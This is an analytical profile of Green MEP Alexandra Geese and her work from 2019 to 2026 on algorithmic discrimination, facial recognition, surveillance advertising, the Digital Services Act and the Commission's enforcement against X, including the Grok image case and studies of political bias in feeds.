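# Alexandra Geese on big tech power, digital rights and EU AI regulation

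## Geese's role in the European Parliament and her early work on AI, 2019–2022

Alexandra Geese is a German politician of the Green party, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, and has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since 2019. She is the digital policy expert of Greens/EFA, the parliamentary group of Green and regionalist parties. She works mainly on the power of large technology companies: what data they may collect, how they choose what people see on their platforms, and how far Europe should depend on them. She is best known as a negotiator of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. She was already working on artificial intelligence before that law existed, mostly out of concern about discrimination.

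According to *Vitae*, the short biography on her website, Alexandra Geese worked full-time as a conference interpreter until 2019. Some of that work was in the Parliament. In *Meet Alexandra Geese* (2019), a Heinrich Böll Foundation interview from soon after her election, she described this as an advantage because she knew the procedures and the stages at which a member can make a difference.

Greens/EFA's *Alexandra Geese* (2023) lists her as a full member of the committees on the internal market and on budgets in her first term, from 2019 to 2024, and as a substitute on regional development. She argued for gender budgeting, which means checking how public spending affects women and men. Greens/EFA elected her a vice-president of the group during that term. According to the European Parliament's *Alexandra GEESE* page, she now sits on the committees for industry, research and energy and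 for women's rights, on the special committee on the European Democracy Shield, and on the delegation for relations with the United States. She is a substitute on the internal market committee and, since February 2025, the Greens' coordinator on the Democracy Shield. Outside Parliament, she co-founded EuroStack, an initiative for European alternatives to foreign technology.

### How Parliament makes law

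An EU law normally begins as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, because Parliament cannot propose one itself. The proposal goes to Parliament and to the Council, where ministers of the member states sit. In Parliament, one committee takes charge, and one of its members, the rapporteur, drafts the changes. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate with the rapporteur. Once Parliament and the Council have each settled a position, their negotiators and the Commission work out a common text in three-way meetings called trilogues. The text becomes law only if Parliament and the Council both approve it.

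A shadow rapporteur has one vote, like any other committee member. Her influence comes from the fact that no group has a majority. The rapporteur needs votes from other groups, so a shadow can trade her group's support for changes to the wording. She can also attend the trilogues, but she can't force in a clause that most of the other groups reject.

A resolution is much weaker. Parliament adopts it alone, and it creates no duty for anyone. Parliament can use a resolution to ask the Commission to propose a law, under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. Geese's early work on AI went into both resolutions that requested a law and resolutions that didn't. They are decent evidence of what she wanted and what she could find a majority for, but they didn't require any company to change a product.

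### Discrimination by algorithm

In 2019, Geese told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that there was no justice in the digital world because a small sector of society controlled it, and that she wanted women and people of colour involved. On 12 February 2020, MEPs passed a resolution on automated decisions and consumer protection. Her Green colleague Petra De Sutter was the rapporteur, and the Greens/EFA press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) credits Geese with initiating the resolution. MEPs asked for clear information on personalised prices, a way to have automated decisions reviewed and corrected, and non-discriminatory data. The release cites online price offers and credit checks as examples of where people face discrimination based on gender or origin.

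The release gives no figures, but an invented example shows how a credit check can go wrong. Suppose a bank trains a scoring model on 10,000 old loans, 9,000 to men and 1,000 to women. The data leave out each borrower's sex but include whether they had a gap in employment. Of the men, 900 had a gap, mostly because they had lost a job, and 270 of those defaulted. Of the women, 400 had a gap, mostly for parental leave, and only 20 of those defaulted. In total, 290 of the 1,300 people with a gap defaulted, or about 22 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. If the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 15 per cent, it refuses everyone with a gap.

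Now 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and they behave like the earlier borrowers. The bank refuses 100 men, 70 of whom would have repaid, and 400 women, 380 of whom would have repaid. It wrongly rejects about 8 per cent of the creditworthy men and 40 per cent of the creditworthy women. Nobody at the bank intended this. Most of the old loans went to men, so the model scored everyone by the men's pattern, and whoever designed it did not think to record why people had stopped working.

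Geese could propose remedies in the summer of 2020, when the internal market committee made her rapporteur for its opinion on AI ethics. (An opinion is one committee's advice to the committee in charge.) The committee adopted it on 7 July by 39 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, and the text is included in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). The committee asked for diverse teams of developers and for training data that represent the people concerned, with bias removed where possible. It wanted authorities to have the power to audit the data. It also said consumers should be able to learn that an algorithm was being used, reach a human with the power to decide, contest the result and get an impartial human review.

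In the bank example, some of these remedies work better than others. If the records held 5,000 loans to each sex, with each sex's rates of gaps and defaults unchanged, the default rate among people with a gap would fall to 10 per cent and the bank would accept them all. That would end the unfairness to women, but the bank would also be lending to men with a 30 per cent chance of defaulting, and would soon want a better predictor. Recording the reason for the gap would be a better fix, and a diverse team could help here, because a developer who has taken parental leave is more likely to think of it. Human review would help a woman who complains, provided she finds out that she was rejected because of the gap. An audit would expose the whole pattern, but only if the auditor knows which applicants are women, and the committee left open where that information would come from. The problem is harder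 for ethnic origin, because the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts the use of such data.

What Geese had wanted went further than what her committee adopted. The volunteer-run database Parltrack's *195 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2020/2012(INL)* collects the changes that carried her name, in her own committee and in the legal affairs committee, which was in charge. Set beside the adopted opinion, they give an idea of what the 39 votes cost:

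- She wanted the applications with the highest risk to be illegal. The opinion kept the idea that duties should rise with risk but contains no illegal class.
- She wanted to keep any system that affects a person's access to resources out of the lowest risk class, which would plainly have caught the credit check. The committee settled on access to "public benefits", although a loan model might still count as a system that may harm an individual.
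- On publicly funded systems, her text was that code and trained models "should" be public by default. In the opinion they "could" be, if the developer agrees.
- Her demand for binding rules on transparency reports, in which companies would describe their efforts against discrimination, is missing from the opinion.

The committee adopted several of her other passages almost unchanged. It agreed that ethical guidance is not enough to make businesses act fairly, and that consumers need stronger rights than the traditional rights to information and disclosure. It repeated her calls for independent oversight of algorithmic systems and for the Commission to fund AI that addresses environmental and climate problems. It also wanted the European body that would advise national authorities to have a diverse and gender-balanced leadership, because algorithms have a "disproportionate impact" on women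 and minorities.

Another of her amendments proposed measuring risk by combining how bad the damage could be with how likely it is. The criteria included the number of people affected, whether they could go elsewhere, and whether anyone could reverse the decision. She also wanted to count frequent small violations that add up, and effects on elections and public opinion. The committee did not adopt the list. The list is of interest mainly because harm to society as a whole, rather than to one applicant, became central to her later work on platforms. In October 2020 the full Parliament adopted the ethics resolution by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020).

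A year later, in *The Parliamentary View* (2021), an interview with the German internet industry association eco, Geese put the case more sharply. She distinguished AI for machines, which makes industry more efficient and which she wanted Europe to invest in, from AI that evaluates people, which she said "always" leads to discrimination. That claim is too strong. One of her own 2020 amendments accepted that well-governed software could help counter bias, and a scoring model should be compared with the bank manager it replaces, who may discriminate more and leaves less of a record. She made a stronger case for regularly reviewing every system that judges people or affects their access to resources, since a system that keeps learning can drift after it passes its first check. She also wanted civil society involved, because the people these systems disadvantage most are the least involved in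 building them. She found the Commission's draft AI Act, then five months old, too weak on both reviews and civil society involvement.

The evidence for these claims is thin. In these texts and interviews, Geese asserts the discrimination and names where it happens, but she does not cite a measured case. The mechanism is real enough, but she does not address how often it operates in European lending or online pricing.

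### The vote on AI in policing

In the eco interview, Geese also called for a general ban on automated facial recognition in public settings, which she saw as a gateway for abuse, and pointed to China. This was a harder line than in 2020, when her amendments would have banned AI for mass surveillance and private actors' use of biometric technology in public spaces, but allowed public authorities to make targeted use of it under judicial review.

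Parliament voted on the issue on 5 October 2021, when it considered a report on AI in criminal matters from its civil liberties committee. Patrick Breyer of the Pirate Party, rather than Geese, negotiated the report for the Greens/EFA group as shadow rapporteur (Greens/EFA, *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance*, 2021). The committee opposed predictive policing (the use of software to forecast crime) and wanted a ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces.

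The European People's Party (EPP), the large centre-right group, tried to soften the text with three amendments, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police*. One allowed police to use predictive systems with "the utmost caution" and safeguards against bias. Another replaced the moratorium on facial recognition with better technical standards and stronger democratic oversight. Under the third, the Commission would stop funding mass surveillance only if it broke EU or national law, with exceptions that a judge had authorised beforehand for specific purposes and within limits of place and time. Tom Vandenkendelaere made the group's case in the debate. He argued that terrorists, traffickers and money launderers had moved online, and that it was too easy to call for bans without considering what police officers face. He wanted a strong legal framework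 and said he was not offering anyone carte blanche.

Geese called it "simply outrageous" that the conservatives were still pushing "their idea of an AI police state", and cited the more than 60,000 Europeans who had signed a petition against biometric mass surveillance. Neither argument is very persuasive. The petition was a European citizens' initiative, which needs a million signatures before the Commission has to respond, and police states don't usually require a judge's prior authorisation. The EPP's funding clause was weak, though, because a promise not to pay for unlawful surveillance adds little to the law that already forbids it.

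Her group had a better argument in the error rates, which it put at up to 99 per cent. That presumably means the share of alarms that are false, which can be this high even when the software judges most people correctly. If ten of the 100,000 people who walk past a station camera are wanted, and the software spots all ten but wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others, police get about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones. About 99 per cent of the alarms are then false, although the software judged 99 per cent of the passers-by correctly. Better software weakens this objection, because at one false match in 100,000 the same camera would give about one false alarm for ten hits. But it does not address the other worry, that an accurate network of cameras can follow everyone.

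MEPs rejected the three amendments and adopted the report by 377 votes to 248.

### The special committee on AI

Throughout this period, Geese was also the Greens/EFA coordinator on the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which started work in September 2020. A coordinator organises the group's members on a committee and negotiates with the other groups. Pingen (2022), in *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, summarised the committee's task as exploring the effect of AI on the EU economy, analysing how other countries approached the technology, and setting out next steps.

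The rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German conservative from the EPP. According to Bertuzzi (2022), in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, his draft annoyed the progressive groups, who thought it focused too much on a race that Europe was inevitably losing. Extensive redrafting removed a warning that Europe could become a "digital colony" of China, as well as Voss's calls to reform the GDPR, at the insistence of MEPs from the left to the centre.

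It is hard to tell how much of this was Geese's doing. Damian Boeselager, another German member of the group, tabled its amendments on how the EU should supervise AI, which are in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021). Voss had said he preferred an advisory board to a "costly new EU Agency for AI". The Greens/EFA text deleted that preference and kept only the call for a well-resourced supervisor. The two sides were closer on regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under an authority's supervision with some rules relaxed. Much of Boeselager's amendment on these matches Voss's word for word. Boeselager also claimed credit for strong language on access to data for researchers and small firms. He is the only Green named on the changes, but Geese may have shaped more of this than the documents show, since a coordinator does much of her work out of sight.

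In the finished report, MEPs warned that the EU was falling behind in technology and that undemocratic countries might set the standards. They set out a roadmap to 2030 covering research, data, skills, industry and law enforcement, and wanted stricter regulation for riskier uses. Pingen (2022), in *MEPs Warn against Mass Surveillance through AI*, reported that they also considered using AI to monitor or spy on citizens, especially in policing, border control and the courts, inconsistent with EU values. The MEPs took no position on facial recognition itself, over which Greens and conservatives had clashed months earlier.

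Geese still voted for the report, which the committee adopted on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The roll call in the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022) shows that Geese, Boeselager and Kim van Sparrentak voted in favour, two members of The Left voted against, and the nationalist and right-wing conservative groups abstained. The plenary adopted it on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. Greens/EFA members cast 63 votes for the resolution and none against, with two abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. No member of The Left supported it. Several parliamentary officials had told Bertuzzi not to overstate the report's link to the AI Act, on which they expected far tougher negotiations.

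## The campaign against surveillance advertising and the Digital Services Act, 2020–2022

While the special committee on AI was still at work, Geese was also negotiating the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law that would bind companies directly. The Commission proposed it in December 2020. Parliament's internal market committee took charge of the proposal, with the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose as rapporteur and Geese as shadow rapporteur for Greens/EFA. On advertising, the Commission proposed little more than transparency, but Geese wanted to change how platforms make their money.

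### How tracking-based advertising works

Surveillance advertising, or tracking-based advertising, starts with websites and apps that carry trackers from outside companies. The trackers record what a person reads, searches for and buys, and often where they are. Advertising companies and data brokers combine these records into a profile and add guesses about, for example, the person's income, health or political views.

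In a study commissioned by Geese's group, McCann, Stronge and Jones (2021) describe how newspapers and other websites sell advertising space on the open market. When someone clicks on an article, the website creates a "bid request" for each free advertising slot. The request contains an ID for the reader, the page address and details such as year of birth, gender, location and interests. Companies that buy space for advertisers receive the request, and their software works out what the reader is worth and bids. The winner places its advert and keeps a copy of the data. This usually takes a fraction of a second.

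McCann and colleagues estimated that at least 84 billion bid requests about EU internet users go out every day, or 304 per person. They multiplied the number of users without ad blockers by the average number of page visits, the average number of adverts per page and the share of adverts sold at auction, so an error in any of these figures makes the total wrong by the same proportion. Losing bidders also see the data, so the privacy problem doesn't depend on the exact number.

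On its own pages, Facebook holds the data and sells the ad space itself, so it doesn't need to send profiles around in this way. An advertiser describes the people it wants to reach, and Facebook finds them.

### Why Geese wanted a ban

In one of the DSA amendments listed in Parltrack's *384 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2020/0361(COD)*, Geese argues that a few platforms have enormous reach, hold large datasets and work at several levels of the advertising trade at once, which disadvantages traditional media and rival advertising services. This is plausible because a company with more users has more data, so it can sell more precise advertising and spend the income on attracting more users. Google took in $147 billion from advertising in 2020 and Facebook $84 billion, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Corporate lobbying undermined the EU’s push to ban surveillance ads*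 (2022).

The same amendment states that some online advertising rewards people who publish or amplify harmful content. Tracking does this quite directly on the open market. Suppose a car maker pays a newspaper €10 to show an advert a thousand times to likely buyers. With tracking, it can recognise the same people later on a website full of invented health scares and show them the advert there for €1. The newspaper loses the sale, and the other site earns money from its false stories. If advertisers could see only the topic of the page, few would choose to advertise alongside health scares.

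The link is weaker on the platforms themselves. In Greens/EFA's *Digital Services Act final trilogue* (2022), published on the day of the last DSA negotiations, Geese called for an end to "algorithms that make fear and hatred driven posts go viral". She had some evidence that such algorithms exist. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech tried to stop data access for NGOs and public scrutiny* (2022), the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Facebook's recommender system had amplified hate and disinformation, and that the company knew. But that evidence concerns how Facebook ranks posts, not how it targets adverts. Adverts matched to the topic of a page also earn money each time someone sees them, so a platform without tracking would still have a reason to keep people scrolling. McCann and colleagues accepted that companies would still compete for attention after a ban, and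 could still collect personal data to run their recommender systems. Changing the feed therefore required separate rules, and Geese proposed some of these too.

### The Tracking-free Ads Coalition

Geese co-founded the Tracking-free Ads Coalition, a group of MEPs that launched at an online event on 28 January 2021. *ICCL's Dr Johnny Ryan keynotes European Parliament launch of Tracking-free Ads Coalition* (Ryan, 2021) lists 13 founding members, including her. In *Broad support for strictly regulating tracking ads*, the coalition counted 19, from the Social Democrats, the liberals of Renew Europe, Greens/EFA and The Left. The other six may have signed up too late for Ryan's list. None of the founders came from the EPP, the largest group in Parliament, and this later became a problem.

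At its launch, the coalition said it would investigate whether Europe should prevent online surveillance. Its members jointly pledged to regulate it strictly, but not all of them demanded a ban at that stage. More than 25 outside organisations joined as supporters at first, including the digital rights network EDRi. By September there were 44, all of which wanted EU law to ban tracking adverts, according to BEUC (2021), the European consumer organisation.

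The version of Geese's amendments for the legal affairs committee would have banned online services from collecting or processing any personal data to decide who sees an advert. It still allowed contextual advertising, which uses the topic of the page, the language of the device or the reader's region, provided that this did not identify anyone. The ban covered newspaper websites as well as platforms, so it would have ended the auctions. Some of her amendments had other signatories too. The one on power and harmful content, for example, also appears in Parltrack's *Activities of Martin SCHIRDEWAN related to 2020/0361(COD)*, which covers a member of The Left. The list of her amendments is therefore good evidence of what she supported, but weaker evidence of what she wrote.

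### The 2021 study and the industry's reply

Greens/EFA presented the study by McCann and colleagues on 12 October 2021, and Geese hosted a public webinar on it the next day. The researchers drew on market data, earlier reports and interviews. They thank 21 named interviewees, including people from The Guardian, The New York Times and the German publisher Axel Springer, but list no one from Google or Facebook.

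The researchers reported that intermediaries take between 35 and 70 per cent of the advertiser's money when adverts use tracking. The lower figure comes from the UK's competition authority, and the higher one from a 2016 test in which The Guardian bought its own advertising space and received 30p of each pound. Publishers that use Kobler, a contextual advertising platform, keep 85 per cent. The researchers concluded that publishers could earn as much as before even if a ban reduced the price or volume of adverts.

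If publishers now keep 30 per cent, spending on their pages could fall by almost two thirds before they lost money. If they keep 65 per cent, it could fall by only about a quarter. The study's summary uses the 30 per cent figure, as does Mangin's news report, *DSA, Greens/EFA fuel debate over ban on targeted online advertising*. The 85 per cent figure comes from a single company, Kobler, and one of its employees was among the interviewees. It may well be accurate for Kobler, but it is weak evidence for predicting a whole market.

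Some publishers in the study said that there was little demand for contextual adverts, that news and sport pages were hard to sell this way, and that many companies had refused to appear beside articles about Covid. They also feared that the money would move to Google and Facebook, which have the widest range of pages to sell. McCann and colleagues answered that demand would grow once advertisers had no alternative, and that total advertising spending has stayed between 1 and 1.4 per cent of GDP since the 1930s, apart from one large dip. That is a fair reason to expect total spending to hold up, but it can't be used to predict a newspaper's share. The researchers admitted that without strong competition rules a ban could make the largest companies more powerful, which would defeat half of Geese's purpose.

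After Parliament voted on the DSA in January 2022, the advertising industry's trade body, IAB Europe, said in a statement quoted by the US news outlet The Markup that existing law already tightly regulated the use of personal data in advertising. It said the new rules risked undermining "the entire ad-supported digital economy". Facebook and others argued that small firms depend on targeting because they can't afford print or television. McCann and colleagues called this overblown, since a local shop could still advertise to people looking at events nearby and an online shop could advertise beside related content. Advertising beside related content should work for a shop that sells climbing shoes, because climbers read about climbing, but less well for one that sells shoes for wide feet. The researchers did not measure what small firms would lose, so they did not refute the industry's objection.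 They did note, however, that small firms are the least able to protect themselves from the fraud in the present system.

### From committee to final law

When the study came out, Geese said a majority for the ban was uncertain. "Some groups are for the ban, the EPP is strongly against", she said. In December 2021 the internal market committee agreed on its version of the DSA without a ban.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, blamed the companies. It counted 613 lobby encounters on the DSA in MEPs' own records since the Commission's proposal, and said that big technology firms had by far the most access. Google had 23 encounters, Facebook 16, Amazon 15 and Microsoft 12, together about one in nine of the total. The records are incomplete, and the companies' trade associations lobbied too. Facebook also paid for an advertising campaign aimed at policy-makers.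 The figures don't show that lobbying changed the result, and the opposition of the largest group in Parliament explains much of it.

The full Parliament voted on amendments on 19 January 2022 and announced the results the next morning. It rejected an outright ban on targeted advertising (Meyer, 2022, *European lawmakers vote to ban online advertising based on sensitive information*), but backed bans on targeting minors and on using sensitive data, such as sexuality or political views. An amendment against tracking walls, which shut out anyone who refuses to be tracked, passed by 329 votes to 303, with 60 abstentions. Parliament adopted its whole position on 20 January by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions.

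In Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes on constitution for the internet* (2022), Geese called the limits on advertising "a groundbreaking success". Her Green colleague Kim van Sparrentak said in the same release that the DSA fell short because personalised algorithms would remain the default. Both had a point, since Parliament had rejected the ban that Geese wanted, but the Council, according to The Markup, was asking only for more transparency about targeted adverts.

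Negotiators reached a deal in April 2022 after 16 hours of talks. Parliament's two bans survived in a narrower form. Platforms may not use profiling to target adverts at people they are reasonably certain are minors, and they may not target adverts at anyone using profiling based on sensitive data. Negotiators dropped the rule against tracking walls. They kept a ban on manipulative design, but it does not cover practices that the GDPR already regulates, such as requests for consent to tracking. The new limits apply only to online platforms, so the auctions on newspaper websites could continue under the GDPR. In 2025 the Commission proposed changing the GDPR's rules on tracking.

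Parliament approved the law on 5 July 2022. The day before, Patrick Breyer, the Pirate Party MEP from Geese's group who had co-founded the coalition, told the chamber that they had tried to overcome the business model of pervasive tracking "but failed", as he records in *Digital Services Act no game-changer*. His verdict is the more accurate one on advertising.

### What the DSA requires

The strictest duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They would apply, for example, to a video platform of this size that wants to change how it ranks political clips shortly before an election.

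- **Article 34** obliges it to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate or public security; and harm to public health, minors or people's well-being, including gender-based violence. The platform must consider how its recommender and advertising systems contribute.
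- **Article 35** obliges it to reduce the risks it finds with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. It could change the ranking again, for example, or stop paying for certain clips.
- **Article 38** gives users at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. On the video platform this could be a list of the newest clips.
- **Article 39** requires a public, searchable archive of adverts. It must show who paid for an advert, when it ran, how many people it reached and which groups the advertiser targeted or excluded.
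- **Article 40** lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, through the national authority where the platform has its EU base. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can also get data that is already public on the platform.

If the platform breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for breaching Articles 39 and 40.

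Geese did not invent this machinery. Her amendments show the Commission's draft underneath, and all five articles were already there in some form. She pressed to make every one of them stronger:

| Subject | What Geese proposed in 2021 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts | No use of personal data | Limits for minors and sensitive data |
| Systemic risks | Add business models that threaten democracy, and environmental harm | Neither is a separate risk |
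| Feed without profiling | On all platforms, switched on by default | On very large platforms, if the user chooses it |
| Advertising archive | Keep adverts for seven years | One year |
| Internal data | Open to NGOs and media as well; no objections over trade secrets | Open to approved researchers; platforms may raise trade secrets |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent, in the article on national penalties | 6 per cent |
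| Supervisor of the largest platforms | A new, independent European agency | Mainly the Commission |

Geese lost on most of the numbers and defaults but did better on the details. The Commission's draft on feeds mentioned "any options" that platforms "may have made available", which a company could have read as making them voluntary. The final law clearly requires platforms to offer one. As she had asked, the ad archive covers groups excluded from targeting and paid posts by influencers. A platform can cite trade secrets when requesting changes to a data demand, but the authority decides. Other MEPs and campaigners wanted some of the same things, so these results can't be credited to Geese alone.

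One of Geese's defeats came from within her own group, over her proposal that people who upload videos to pornographic platforms verify themselves by email and mobile phone. She wanted to help victims whose images are shared without their consent, although the proposal asked companies to hold more data about people and she otherwise wanted them to hold less. In *EU Digital Services Act*, Breyer listed stopping the collection of uploaders' phone numbers among his successes, because a leak could endanger sex workers.

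Her changes to Article 35 would have mattered more in later disputes. She wanted to require platforms to "eliminate, prevent and mitigate" the risks they found, and to make the law's list of measures compulsory where it applied. The final law leaves the choice of measures largely to the platform, and the Commission has to show that the measures chosen were inadequate. The agency she proposed could not have taken instructions from any government or EU institution. The Commission, which enforces these rules, also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest platforms are based.

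## Enforcing the Digital Services Act against X and other platforms, 2023–2026

X, formerly Twitter, became the first test of whether the Commission would use its new powers against an American company. Elon Musk had bought the platform in October 2022. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023. On 12 July 2024 it sent X its preliminary findings, which are accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides. The findings covered misleading design, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. On 17 January 2025, five weeks before a German federal election, the Commission also demanded internal documents on changes to X's recommender system and access to some of its technical interfaces.

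### The fine and what Geese wanted

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches. X gave its blue checkmark to anyone who paid, without properly checking their identity, which exposed users to impersonation and other scams. Its advertising archive was incomplete and unreliable. X also obstructed researchers who wanted public data, partly through terms of use that banned automated collection. The Commission based the fine on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026).

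Geese had pushed for such a decision for years. In her press release of the same day, *€120 Million Fine for X Sends a Political Signal* (2025), she called it "an important start, but not a breakthrough", because it left out the recommender system, which she regards as "the central lever of manipulation". She thought X could treat the fine as a cost of doing business. She wanted a second decision, under Article 34, on the risk to elections and public debate, along with daily penalties and, if necessary, "direct interventions in the recommender algorithms".

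The DSA allows some of this. Daily penalties can reach 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover. They are meant to force compliance, so X would first have to miss a deadline. Geese also said that X should not get "another action plan on paper", although the law she helped negotiate requires a plan when one of the largest platforms breaches its special duties.

The Commission would not have to judge political content if it ordered X to stop its algorithm from boosting particular accounts, or to make the feed without profiling the default. If it ordered X to give each party a fair share of the feed, someone would have to decide whether "fair" means a party's share of posts, votes or likes.

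Alexandre Alaphilippe, who runs the disinformation research organisation EU DisinfoLab, was on Geese's side of the argument but did not think the fine was small. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026) pointed out that X had reportedly lost €753 million in 2022. He was more annoyed that the Commission announced its decision in a press release on a Friday afternoon and then refused to publish the full text, partly on the grounds that companies might become less willing to cooperate. The US House of Representatives published the full text in mid-January 2026. Alaphilippe thought it showed diligent work by the Commission, which had demanded X's internal documents, used evidence from civil society groups and rejected X's claim that it needed more guidelines before it could comply.

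### Grok, the appeals and the action plan

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI that X had built into the platform, a photo of a real person and ask it to undress them. Grok did this to children too. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Greens/EFA's *DSA*, a press release on the case, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of just over three million sexualised images of people of any age.

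On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. It also extended its earlier investigation into X's recommender system, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The extension resolved a doubt Geese had raised in December, when she said it was unclear whether the Commission was still looking at the suppression of political speech.

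Geese called the Grok case "clear-cut" but said the investigation came too late. She wanted the Commission to act before the next elections "rather than admiring the problem afterwards". The press release also cites a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the Commission had earlier stopped the investigation because of US tariff threats.

The case does look fairly simple. X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none mentions Grok as a risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it in both cases. One report also classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Geese's complaint about speed seems justified, because the investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. By then, the Commission had also announced no ruling on the recommender system.

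Meanwhile, X was contesting the fine. The heise online article *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases filed on 16 February 2026, one each from X's companies, X.AI Holdings and Musk. They went to the EU's General Court, where such cases usually take well over a year.

X also submitted the action plan that Geese had dismissed in advance. In it, X promised a better advertising archive, free access to public data for eligible researchers and an end to the ban on automatic data collection. The national regulators, who advise the Commission through the Board for Digital Services, judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway on 16 July, after clarifying several points, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry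 it out and must then submit an independent audit.

Geese probably understates the importance of this part of the case. Researchers who want to know what X's algorithm does mostly have to set up fake accounts and watch what appears, or go to court. Democracy Reporting International, based in Germany, won access to X's data in a German court to study possible manipulation around the Hungarian elections. If X keeps its promises, more people will be able to test Geese's claims about its feed.

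### Does X favour the far right?

In *Online platforms, Foreign Interference and the Spread of Disinformation*, a press conference handout from 17 December 2025, Geese wrote that platforms such as X and TikTok "deliberately" send users far-right content, and that in the German election X "massively suppressed" the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens while boosting "Putin-friendly parties". Proving these claims would require evidence that exposure was unequal, that the algorithm caused it and that X intended it. Unequal exposure is well supported and the algorithm's role is partly supported, but there is hardly any evidence of intent.

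Geese relies most directly on a study by Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*. They created two X accounts that followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. From 3 to 31 January 2025, they opened the accounts' feeds every half hour and saved the first 35 posts. They compared the politicians who appeared in "For You", X's default feed, with everything 436 German politicians had posted.

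The far-right AfD wrote 15.2 per cent of the politicians' posts but got 37.9 per cent of their appearances in the feed. BSW, a small left-wing populist party, gained about three times as much in relative terms. The table also includes TikTok figures from a University of Potsdam study that Geese also cites. *Democracy in the feed* (Jensen, Schrödel and Freihse, 2025) summarises that study, which used 268 simulated users aged 21 to 25 across four platforms.

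| Party | X: share of posts | X: share of feed | TikTok: share of uploads | TikTok: share of feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 15.2% | 37.9% | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| BSW | 1.4% | 10.6% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| SPD | 12.5% | 1% | 24.1% | 14.1% |

The Left gained most on TikTok relative to its uploads, with 9.7 per cent of the videos uploaded and 27.6 per cent of those in the feed. The figures fit Geese's complaint that users rarely saw the Greens and the SPD better than her claim that platforms favour the far right. "Putin-friendly" fits the AfD and BSW on X, but it does not explain The Left's success on TikTok well. Tone is a simpler explanation. Jensen and colleagues report that 70 per cent of the AfD's communication was negative or critical, as was 83 per cent of The Left's and 90 per cent of BSW's. Researchers quoted in the University of Copenhagen's *AfD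 dominated TikTok in the German election* also suggest that TikTok may favour conflict "regardless of political position".

A feed can give parties unequal exposure even when it applies the same rule to all of them. If two parties each publish 100 posts and the feed shows every post with more than 1,000 likes, a party with 40 such posts will get 80 per cent of the exposure when the other has 10. AfD posts attracted more likes and retweets than those of other parties, especially after Musk began endorsing the party on 20 December 2024.

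After Prama and colleagues allowed for likes, views and similar measures, posts from the AfD, BSW and the CSU, Bavaria's mainstream conservative party, still appeared more often than expected. Each AfD post appeared about one extra time per test account, and each BSW post about four. But the model explained only 7 per cent of the variation in how often posts appeared, and party accounted for about one percentage point of that. The text of the posts, trending topics and X's guesses about the accounts' interests could all have contributed. The researchers say they can't identify the cause.

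Nieman Lab's *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (2025) describes a different test, which the campaign group Global Witness ran before the same election. Its investigators opened new accounts on factory-reset devices, followed only the four major parties and their leaders, and looked at five recent posts from each. On X, 72 per cent of the political content that then appeared in "For You" leaned right, compared with 74 per cent on TikTok and 59 per cent on Instagram. The AfD was polling at about 20 per cent, but 64 per cent of the partisan posts that X recommended supported the party, as did 78 per cent of those that TikTok recommended.

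Because the test used clean accounts, a user's own history cannot explain these numbers. However, the test did not count what people were posting. If AfD supporters post far more than other parties' supporters, even a feed that picked posts at random would show far more of their posts.

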